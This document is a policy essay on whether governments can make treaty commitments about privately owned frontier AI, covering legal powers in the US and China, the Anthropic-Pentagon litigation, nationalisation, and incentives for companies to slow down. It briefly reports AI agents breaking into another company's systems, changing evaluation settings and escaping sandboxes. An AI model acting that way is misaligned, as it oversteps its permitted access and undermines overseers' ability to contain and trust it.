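Legal power over a technology's owners can be enough for a government to make promises about it, as American promises about privately owned nuclear fuel after 1964 show. No government owns the leading AI models, but that alone does not establish the argument's third premise, that no government holds frontier AI in a way that would let it offer, share or withhold the technology.

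A government *owns* a technology when it has title to it, as the US government had to the plants at Hanford. It *controls* a technology by law when it can order or forbid something whether or not the owner agrees, which lets it promise other states a result. It only *influences* a technology when it can ask, pay or threaten but the owner can still refuse, so it can promise other states only that it will try. For example, The New York Times reported in December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and the companies restricted access to their findings but announced no pause.

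### How a treaty comes to bind a company

Treaties bind states, not companies. Signing a treaty commits a country to little more than not undermining it while deciding whether to join. Ratification makes the treaty binding on the state, and in the United States the President needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify. The legislature then usually has to pass a law that turns the state's promises into duties for companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly requires. Under that law, an agency can issue conditional licences, inspect companies' compliance, and fine or prosecute those that break the conditions.

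In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that a presidential order cannot substitute for that law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a state cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty. A government that ratifies a treaty without passing the laws needed to carry it out is therefore responsible for conduct it may have no power to stop.

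American presidents can avoid the Senate by making executive agreements instead of treaties. But then they can deliver only what existing law allows, and a successor can often withdraw. An American promise about AI made this way would therefore depend heavily on the powers Congress had already granted.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is probably the closest precedent for a treaty that allows private activity in a field with obvious military uses. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a United Nations declaration under which only states could operate in space. The United States objected. That July a government rocket launched Telstar, a communications satellite paid for by the telephone company AT&T. In August Congress authorised a private company, Comsat, to run a satellite network.

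The United States and the Soviet Union reached a compromise in a 1963 UN declaration and carried it over into Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Companies may operate in space, but only with "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, which bears international responsibility for their activities as it does for those of its own agencies. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object or allows a launch from its territory is also liable for damage the object does to other countries. The Soviet Union gave up its proposed ban on private space activity, and in return it could hold the United States responsible for anything an American company did in orbit.

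In December 2021 China complained to the UN that its space station had twice had to avoid satellites of Starlink, the network run by the American company SpaceX, and reminded other members that states are responsible for private activities in space. The US government disputed that the satellites had posed a significant danger. Government supervision sometimes fails. In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm, put four very small satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because it worried that nobody could track them reliably. Swarm later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty.

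Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty shows that rival superpowers can accept private activity in a sensitive field if a government answers for it. It is weaker evidence that they would accept this under an agreement that severely restricts companies. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, neither of which any company wanted to build, and it doesn't limit how powerful a private rocket may be. Hardly any private space industry existed in 1967 to object. An AI agreement would probably restrict some of the things AI companies most want to do. It would also be harder to monitor, because the supervising state and its rivals can both see a rocket launch from a known site, while a company can train a model without anyone outside noticing.

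### What the United States can order

The American government has several legal powers over AI companies, but Congress wrote most of them for other purposes. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, the President can make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and demand information about an industry. President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the Act to require companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

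The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting things made than to stopping people from making them. A lawyer might argue that the President's power to allocate facilities extends to computing centres and so could be used to halt a training run, but that would be a new use of the law. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The year before, Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

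Export controls are better suited to a treaty meant to stop the spread of AI. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends advanced chips or technical information abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule did not cover published weights, and export controls do little to limit what a company builds in the United States for American customers.

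The U.S. government's remaining option is a new law. Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and a licensing system for frontier models would resemble the one it set up for reactors in 1954. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that did not pass, stated that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from such models.

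Since then the White House has argued against general licensing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes its March 2026 legislative framework as a conscious decision not to regulate. The framework urged Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development and not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI. Ferguson also notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, has a budget of $10 million, which is less than a top company may pay one senior researcher.

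If Ferguson is right, the third premise describes a policy more than a permanent feature of private industry, and Congress could change that policy by law. Some companies might accept this. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) reports that Anthropic is promoting a draft bill that would let regulators block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He considers these thresholds outrageously high. But even with high thresholds, a power to block releases would be the kind of legal control that a government could put into an international agreement.

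### The June order on review before release

The measures Washington has adopted so far are voluntary. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was too powerful for immediate public release, mainly because of its skill at hacking. Officials drafted an executive order in response, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. He cancelled the event because, PBS reported, he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

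Trump signed a reduced version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits the American lead partly to refusing to burden the industry with regulation. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to review their most capable models before release. Mitchell notes that it requires no licence, permit or clearance. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the order still creates some lasting arrangements, including classified tests that the NSA will run.

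Agencies had until 1 August to design the details (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Finishing it was the last step the order required, so the United States formally has a working system of review before release, but the terms are not public and companies can stay out of it.

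The scheme may be stronger than it looks. Another law firm, Taft, advises companies in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part may become an industry norm, and a developer that wants government contracts might not feel free to refuse. Officials could also learn from the reviews how to test frontier models, which any serious agreement would require. But the United States could not promise China that every dangerous American model would be reviewed, and China could not check such a promise because it can't read the framework or the NSA's tests. The review also comes before public release, so it need not cover the stronger models that companies keep for their own use.

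The final decision to release a model stays with the company, and often with its chief executive. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares this with the American President's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person can take a decision that might harm millions. She notes, however, that a released model does its harm later, through other people who misuse it. She is otherwise sceptical of nuclear comparisons, but thinks this one is useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to individuals. Private control also complicates diplomacy, because a president commands the weapons covered by a nuclear treaty but has to rely on executives who did not take part in the talks to carry out a treaty on AI.

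### The Department of War and Anthropic

A contract dispute with Anthropic led to the clearest test so far of what the American government can make an AI company do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

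In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from the Department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

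Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, but he did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

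The two designations went to different courts, which disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair hearing and misused one of the laws. She set aside the designation made under that law, the ban on contractors and the order to federal agencies, but accepted that the Department was free to buy its AI from another company.

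On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law about risks in government purchasing, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority considered that enough to meet the definition. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a supplier openly insisting on its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

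On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce the wider bans.

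The dispute with Anthropic might suggest that the United States cannot control its AI companies. The government applied a great deal of pressure and did not get the contract term it wanted. Anthropic told the court that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it still refused. Unlike DuPont, which had one customer for its plutonium, Anthropic has a large commercial business and could afford to lose the military as a customer.

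But an AI treaty would usually require the government to restrict what companies do, whereas Anthropic was resisting a demand to do more. Legislatures routinely forbid companies to sell dangerous products, and this is much easier to defend in court than forcing a company to provide a service it thinks unsafe. Lin's ruling also didn't give AI companies a general right to escape regulation. She objected that officials had punished speech, skipped procedures and applied a statute too broadly. A law that Congress wrote for the purpose and applied to every developer would avoid most of those objections.

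Joel Thayer (2026) sides with the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court shared this worry and wrote of AI models shutting down during an operation. A government that worries about its own armed forces depending on a private company might worry equally about a treaty obligation that only such a company can carry out.

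According to Fortune, Justice Department lawyers in the case told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If the American government cannot tell what an American company's model will do, it will have trouble vouching for that model to China in an international agreement.

### Incidents that only the company can see

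A government also needs to know what its companies are doing, and at present it often depends on them to tell it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, investigated and published an account the following month. Because the victim was another company, somebody other than OpenAI had a reason to notice. Outsiders know only from OpenAI's own account that agents also ran commands on its research computers that month and changed the settings of an evaluation.

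Nuclear accidents are harder to hide than AI accidents. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactivity from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted there had been an accident. Within months, states agreed a convention that requires them to notify one another of such accidents. An AI accident inside a company leaves nothing comparable for foreign governments to measure. If two states agreed to report serious AI incidents to each other, each could pass on only what its companies had told it or its own inspectors had found.

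Laws can narrow this gap. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. That gives California some information, but the state cannot make treaties, and the White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Even a federal duty to report would depend on companies recognising incidents and reporting them honestly, which is why nuclear regulators keep their own inspectors at power stations.

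### China's powers over its companies

Most of China's leading AI developers are private as well. A hedge fund founder set up DeepSeek, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. But *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that ownership is a poor guide to state control in China, because large private companies and state-owned ones depend on the government in similar ways and often carry out its policies. The Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, and state bodies have taken small stakes in parts of some internet companies that give them special rights.

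China also has specific rules for AI of a kind the United States lacks. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 goes further, requiring organisations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation. In 2020 Beijing added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of the video app TikTok.

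On paper, then, China could promise much more on behalf of its companies than the United States could, but in practice its control is less complete. Its generative AI rules mainly govern the content that services provide to the Chinese public, and they exempt research that a company has not yet offered to that public, so they may not cover the most dangerous models. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as alternating between neglect and sudden crackdowns, partly because the top leadership lacks good information about what is happening at lower levels. China also cannot recall the open-weight models its companies have already released.

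Strong control over companies also makes a government harder to trust. A government that can order a company to comply with a treaty can also order it to break the treaty secretly, and China's intelligence law would require the company to keep quiet. American officials could not easily rely on a Chinese company's independence as a safeguard. Chinese officials have somewhat better reasons to expect an American company to resist an improper order, because Anthropic took its own government to court, though they could not count on every company to do so. China may therefore find it easier than the United States to make a promise about AI, but harder to persuade others that it is keeping it.

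### The case for nationalisation

*Nationalisation* means transferring a company or its key assets to the state. Softer forms leave the company in private hands but let the state direct its important decisions. If governments cannot bargain over AI because they do not own the companies, nationalisation would be the most direct solution.

In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He did not believe that the government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, or that a start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies. He thought the companies might become something like defence contractors, with their best researchers working together in a secure building under a government chain of command. He considered formal seizure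 of the companies unlikely.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a government project with a clear lead could first bring in allied democracies, then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves. He had Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind. He thought the lead would also leave time to slow down for safety, which a close race would not.

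Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official proposal. Gibbons quotes its recommendation for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The Commission suggested giving private companies large, long-term contracts and priority in obtaining supplies. Despite the name, it did not propose that the government own the models. It wanted to win a race and said little about an agreement to end one, so people who cite the proposal in favour of international control are using its method for a different purpose.

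Ackerman, arguing from the left, wants the state to seize the AI companies outright, without paying their owners. He sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men and regards control over it as a question of sovereignty. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but as American law stands, this would probably fail. The Act's requisition power lapsed more than seventy years ago, and the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. Buying out the leading companies at market prices would be enormously expensive, since Anthropic alone was approaching a valuation of a trillion dollars before its listing.

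Milder versions have more political support. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. He also cites reports that Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or a share of the profits.

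These milder versions could make an agreement harder to reach. A government that holds half the shares of an AI company receives half the dividends, so it loses money whenever it agrees to limit what the company sells. Unless the shares let it give the company orders, it would gain a financial interest in AI sales without gaining any more control. West Germany's refusal to give up its reactor deal with Brazil shows how firmly a government can defend its exporters even when it does not share in the profits.

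### The case against nationalisation

Thierer objects to every form of state ownership. He thinks it would replace competition with political decisions about which companies and technical approaches to support, and so reduce innovation. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. He is writing about domestic policy, but his preference for regulation suits the legal route to a treaty quite well, because general regulation is how governments control most things they do not own.

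*The Manhattan Trap*, which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman published shortly after the Commission's report, argues that the reasons for an international race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. Such a race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival has a strong reason to attack or sabotage a project that seems close to success, which makes war more likely. Racing also leaves less time to make sure that anyone can control the system, and a government that succeeded would have so much power that its own democracy might not survive.

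They add that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. If they are right, what matters most about any American project is what China would infer from it, and a crash programme under military direction would be about the worst signal Washington could send. Their case is weakest on verification, because each side needs good evidence about the other, and nobody yet has a dependable way to show that a country is not training a dangerous model.

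In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published in late 2024, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought concluded that centralising Western AGI development was probably a bad idea. Merging the Western companies would end the race among them, but it might intensify the race with China, and she thought the overall effect was unclear. The effect on security was also uncertain, because a single project could receive better government protection but would be a more attractive target. Her main concern was concentration of power, since a single developer would have no competitors to restrain it.

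Gibbons's comparison with nuclear launch authority raises the same difficulty. Nationalisation would take the decision to release a model away from a chief executive, but could still leave it with one person, the president. Congress could require several people to agree to a release, but it could do that without nationalising the company.

### A bargaining partner that looks like a weapons programme

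Nationalisation would make negotiations easier, as its supporters argue, by giving other countries a single partner that could carry out what it promised. But it would also look to those countries like the start of a weapons programme, which would make negotiations harder, as opponents argue.

Private ownership makes it harder for governments to promise what AI companies will do, but the difficulty is smaller than it sounds. Governments have negotiated their most detailed arms agreements over weapons they owned, and nobody doubted that the American and Soviet leaders could dismantle their own missiles. But governments did not need to own everything the agreements covered. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah. A government that nationalised AI companies would not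 have to pass laws to control private ones, but it would almost certainly have to pass an equally controversial law to take them over.

A single national project would not give other governments one partner to negotiate with over all of AI. If the United States took over its three leading developers, companies in other countries would still have capable models, and anyone could still run open-weight models. No country could gain the kind of monopoly the United States had on atomic weapons in 1946 by seizing companies on its own territory.

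Nationalising AI companies would alarm other countries less if the companies already looked military, and they do not look very civilian now. Claude runs on classified American systems, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic submitted media reports to the appeals court about its technology's role in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president. American officials have long suspected private Chinese technology companies of working for the Chinese military. A country that already treats its rival's companies as part of the rival's armed forces would learn less from a change of ownership than Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests.

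Secrecy would probably matter more. Private developers sell their models abroad, publish some of their research, disclose their finances to investors and lose staff to competitors, so a foreign government can learn much about them without spying. Aschenbrenner's secure building would cut off most of that information. Chinese analysts would then have to guess how far the project had got, and cautious ones tend to assume the worst.

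State ownership does not have to mean secrecy or military control. When the US Congress created NASA in 1958, it made the agency civilian and left military space work to the Pentagon. Although both governments knew that the same rockets could carry warheads, Kennedy was able to suggest a joint expedition to the Moon in 1963, and American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975. A public AI laboratory on that model, with foreign scientists working in it, would be much less threatening than one under the Department of War. But the people calling for an AI Manhattan Project mostly want it to get ahead of China, and a laboratory open to Chinese scientists would not serve that purpose.

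## Competition between companies and the problem of holding back

The argument's fourth premise is that AI companies have incentives to compete, publish and sell, and that these incentives work against international control. Judging how far competition supports this premise requires distinguishing a company's lead over its rivals from a country's lead over other countries, a distinction that hardly mattered in 1946.

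### A company's lead and a country's lead

A company's lead over its rivals can be much shorter than its country's lead over other countries. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it estimated that open-source developers, foreign programmes and others would match the model within six to eighteen months. But Ferguson, writing at the start of June, thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might have matched it already. If so, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted less than two months, while he estimated that the United States was at least six months ahead of China.

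If Anthropic had stopped work that spring, OpenAI would have taken first place, and the American lead over China would hardly have changed. A company that slows down alone therefore suffers nearly all the losses itself and gives the world very little extra time. If every American company slowed down together, their ranking would stay the same, but the American lead would shrink unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

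In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. The claim about commercial advantage is reasonable if all the companies comply, but whether the United States keeps its lead depends on what Chinese companies do in the meantime and how well export controls on chips hold them back.

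In 1946 the American government held the only lead in atomic weapons. If Truman had stopped production, nobody else in the country could lawfully have continued it. Some competition later developed inside the government. A second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. Teller went on to campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, but when Eisenhower suspended testing in 1958, both laboratories had to stop testing. Today, an American president would probably need a new law to make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stop developing AI.

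### A worked example

Suppose three American companies must each choose whether to hold back so that safety work can catch up or to press on. The numbers are invented. Each company earns 10 if all three hold back, and a company that presses on alone earns 14. If at least one rival presses on, a company earns 3 by holding back and 5 by pressing on.

| What the rivals do | Hold back | Press on, no law | Press on, penalty of 6 |
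|---|---|---|---|
| All hold back | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| At least one presses on | 3 | 5 | −1 |

With no law, pressing on gives a company a better result in both rows: 14 instead of 10 if the others hold back, and 5 instead of 3 if they press on. Every company, cautious or reckless, therefore does better by pressing on, whatever it expects the others to do. All three end up with 5, when they could have had 10 if they had all held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

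If Congress sets a penalty of 6 for pressing on, a company that presses on alone earns 8, less than the 10 it would earn by holding back. If one rival presses on, a company that does the same loses 1, when it could have earned 3 by holding back. All three therefore hold back and earn 10, and none pays the penalty. Each company earns 5 more than it did without the law, so it has a selfish reason to ask for a law that restricts it.

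The penalty has to be larger than 4, the extra profit from pressing on alone. With a penalty of 3, a company could earn 11 by pressing on alone. Its rivals would then earn 2 by following and 3 by staying put, so they would not follow. Under a weak law, the company most willing to break it would therefore take the lead. The same happens with a penalty of 6 if the authorities catch only half of the offenders, because the expected penalty is then 3.

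If a foreign company outside the law presses on, the American companies are always in the bottom row. Holding back still earns them more than pressing on and paying the penalty, so they obey the law and earn 3. Without the law, they would have pressed on and earned 5. On these numbers, the companies prefer an international rule to no rule, and no rule to a purely national one. A company can therefore sincerely ask for rules and still insist that they be international. But a company that wants no rules can make the same demand, knowing that international rules take years to agree.

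If the foreign company's earnings follow the same table, it earns 14 when only the Americans hold back, 10 when everyone does and 5 when nobody does. It would therefore gain from agreeing to hold back together if nobody were doing so yet, but lose if the Americans were already holding back alone. This means that a country that restrains its own companies first gives its rival less reason to join, a problem close to the 1946 dispute over which steps should come first. A law that took effect only when other countries passed equivalent ones would avoid this problem, but it would not reduce the danger in the meantime.

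### What the example leaves out

Real companies choose repeatedly, and this makes restraint easier. Suppose every company holds back until one breaks ranks, after which they all press ahead permanently. The company that breaks ranks gains 4 once and loses 5 in every later round. Holding back is then the better choice for any company that values the next round at more than four ninths as much as the present one, which isn't a demanding condition. But the companies have to notice a breach quickly, and there has to be a next round. If one breach could produce a lead that nobody could overturn, as some people expect from AI that improves itself, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it.

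The example also assumes that pressing on carries no danger. A company that expected to lose more than 4 by pressing on, through an accident, lawsuits or lost customers, would hold back without any law. But most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people, and a company's accounts include only its own share.

The companies in the table are also identical, but a real company may be far enough ahead to pause for a month and stay first. It may also gain from a reputation for caution. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the method works better for a company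 in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. His evidence comes mainly from his own company. I expect the method to spread easy practices, such as publishing risk assessments, much more readily than slower development.

The same numbers could describe either responsible restraint or a cartel, and this limitation matters for the law. Three companies that agreed to release fewer products and keep prices high would also earn 10 each, instead of the 5 each they would earn by competing.

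### Promises without penalties

The companies have already tried promising to hold back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and companies from Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish, by the Paris summit in February 2025, a policy defining which severe risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold.

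Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, and nobody could penalise it. METR counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025, and some signatories missed the deadline. The policies also changed under competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind, partly because it thought stopping would achieve little while rivals carried on. Both companies were making the calculation shown in the bottom row of the table.

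A practice that companies promised in the Seoul commitments is now a legal duty in California, where the law on reporting safety incidents also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developers still decide most of what goes into the framework.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on safety testing, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It cannot order a member to stop, and Ferguson points out that it is not a regulator.

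Ferguson mentions a more successful body from the nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates its members' plants. Every American nuclear utility joined it after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The utilities knew that another accident anywhere could close all of them. Their insurers paid attention to the ratings, and a federal regulator could shut a plant. Most of the utilities were also local monopolies at the time, so one that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose its customers to another utility. AI companies might also fear a common disaster, but they are competing for the same customers.

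Washington's latest effort is closer to the Forum than to the nuclear institute. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

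### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has nevertheless held back without being forced to. In August 2026 it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and that this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). These may have been separate pauses or stages of the same one. Later in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the company had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg thought this weakened the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking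 AI guardrails*, 2026).

OpenAI's pauses in training count against the strongest version of the fourth premise, in which a company can never risk stopping, though how much they prove is less clear. They followed OpenAI's own accidents, when continuing as before would have been hard to defend to customers or courts. OpenAI was also short of computing power. It had just launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Such a company may lose less by pausing its training, because it can use some of the same computers to serve customers. And OpenAI decided for itself when each pause would end.

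Some people inside the companies already wanted more than separate pauses. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be hard to reach.

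Amodei's plan, published that month, has three steps that match the worked example quite closely. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can detect a breach. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others, which it could do because the step demands comparatively little of it and does not stop any work. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help. The third is an attempt to bring in authoritarian governments, to address the problem of the foreign company.

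### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still praises commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, so companies would keep competing within shared limits. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

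OpenAI wants to measure capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word, or piece of a word, is as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. Perplexity is convenient because developers already calculate it during *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

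Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The details appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary from a Japanese news site:

- Loss does not register what a model gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which it practises tasks and learns from its scores. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on an index of overall capability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3, at about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 on the index against 149 for o3.
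- A developer can move the number by changing how it organises training or formats the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

A problem similar to the third drawback has arisen in arms control before. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers, but both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combined measure would be harder to cheat, but it would also give the companies more to disagree about.

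Neither proposal yet has the parts that made the penalty work in the example. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to oaoage, the developers also measure loss with their own software, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the values.

The exchange did produce more information than the companies usually give each other. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors more clearly where it stood. Anthropic then published its own curve within about two weeks. Cooperation might begin this way among companies that expect to deal with each other again, although a company gives up far less by publishing a curve than by stopping a training run.

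### Antitrust law

A company that wants to coordinate a slowdown with its rivals also has to consider the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. American courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their motives. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because cheap engineering could be unsafe. The Court ruled that the Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous.

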